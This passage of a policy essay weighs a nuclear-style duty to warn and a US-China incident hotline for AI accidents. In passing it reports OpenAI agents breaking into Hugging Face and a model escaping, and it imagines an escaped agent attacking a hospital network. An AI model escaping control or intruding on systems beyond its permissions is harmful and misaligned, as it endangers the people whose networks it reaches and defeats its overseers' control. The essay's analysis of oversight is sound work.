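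A series of smaller shocks may have some of the same effect. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, told Fortune (2026) in July that the Hugging Face intrusion might not lead to regulation by itself, but that it followed other "wake-up moments", including Mythos. Two months later, the White House had its accord with developers, and the United States and China had agreed to discuss AI. This sequence fits his view but does not prove that the incidents caused either step.

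### The nuclear precedent

The best-known duty to warn other countries came from the Chernobyl disaster. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation two days later, before the Soviet government had announced the accident. By 26 September governments had adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which took effect the following month. Negotiators could work from guidelines that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had published in 1985. This supports Wilkinson and colleagues' point about preparation.

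The convention covers accidents at any nuclear reactor, and at other facilities such as fuel plants and waste stores, if radiation may cross a border and affect safety in another country. The government responsible must immediately tell the countries at risk, directly or through the IAEA, what happened, when and where. It must then send information that helps them limit the harm. Each member names a contact point that is available at all times. Accidents with nuclear weapons are exempt, although governments may report them voluntarily.

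The United States and the Soviet Union both joined the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident during the Cold War, so rivals can accept a duty to warn without any authority above them. However, the convention has no penalties and relies on governments to admit that something went wrong. In 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, but Russia denied being the source.

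A similar convention for AI would be harder to operate:

- Radiation crosses borders and neighbours can measure it. A dangerous model on a company's servers leaves no trace abroad until it attacks something.
- Governments license nuclear plants and usually hear of accidents quickly. In July 2026 the developer was the one with the information, so a treaty between governments would need domestic laws that make companies report.
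- A reactor accident reveals little that a competitor wants. A report that a model escaped also reveals how capable the model is.
- An accident is fairly easy to recognise. Mythos Preview was dangerous because it worked well, and a duty to report only accidents would not have covered it.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The AI incident channel that the United States announced in September 2026 (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*) is closer to the Cold War hotline than to the 1986 convention. A hotline lets two governments talk in an emergency but does not oblige either to call.

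Suppose an agent escapes from a Chinese developer's test and breaks into an American hospital network, much as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. American officials would see an attack from China and might assume the Chinese government had ordered it. A quick call with enough technical detail to be believable could stop them from retaliating by mistake.

The call will help only if somebody answers and knows what happened. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Knowing what happened is just as important, because Washington cannot warn Beijing about an escaped model if the developer has not reported it. The White House task force began asking developers to report incidents in October, which should help on the American side, though less than a legal duty would.

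The two governments could make the channel more reliable by agreeing on which incidents to report, keeping technical experts on call and practising with minor cases. Regular use for small incidents would be the best sign that it might work in a large one. The channel would still connect only two countries. The 1986 convention entitles a government in Sweden's position to a warning, but a country outside the AI channel would depend on Washington or Beijing to pass one on.
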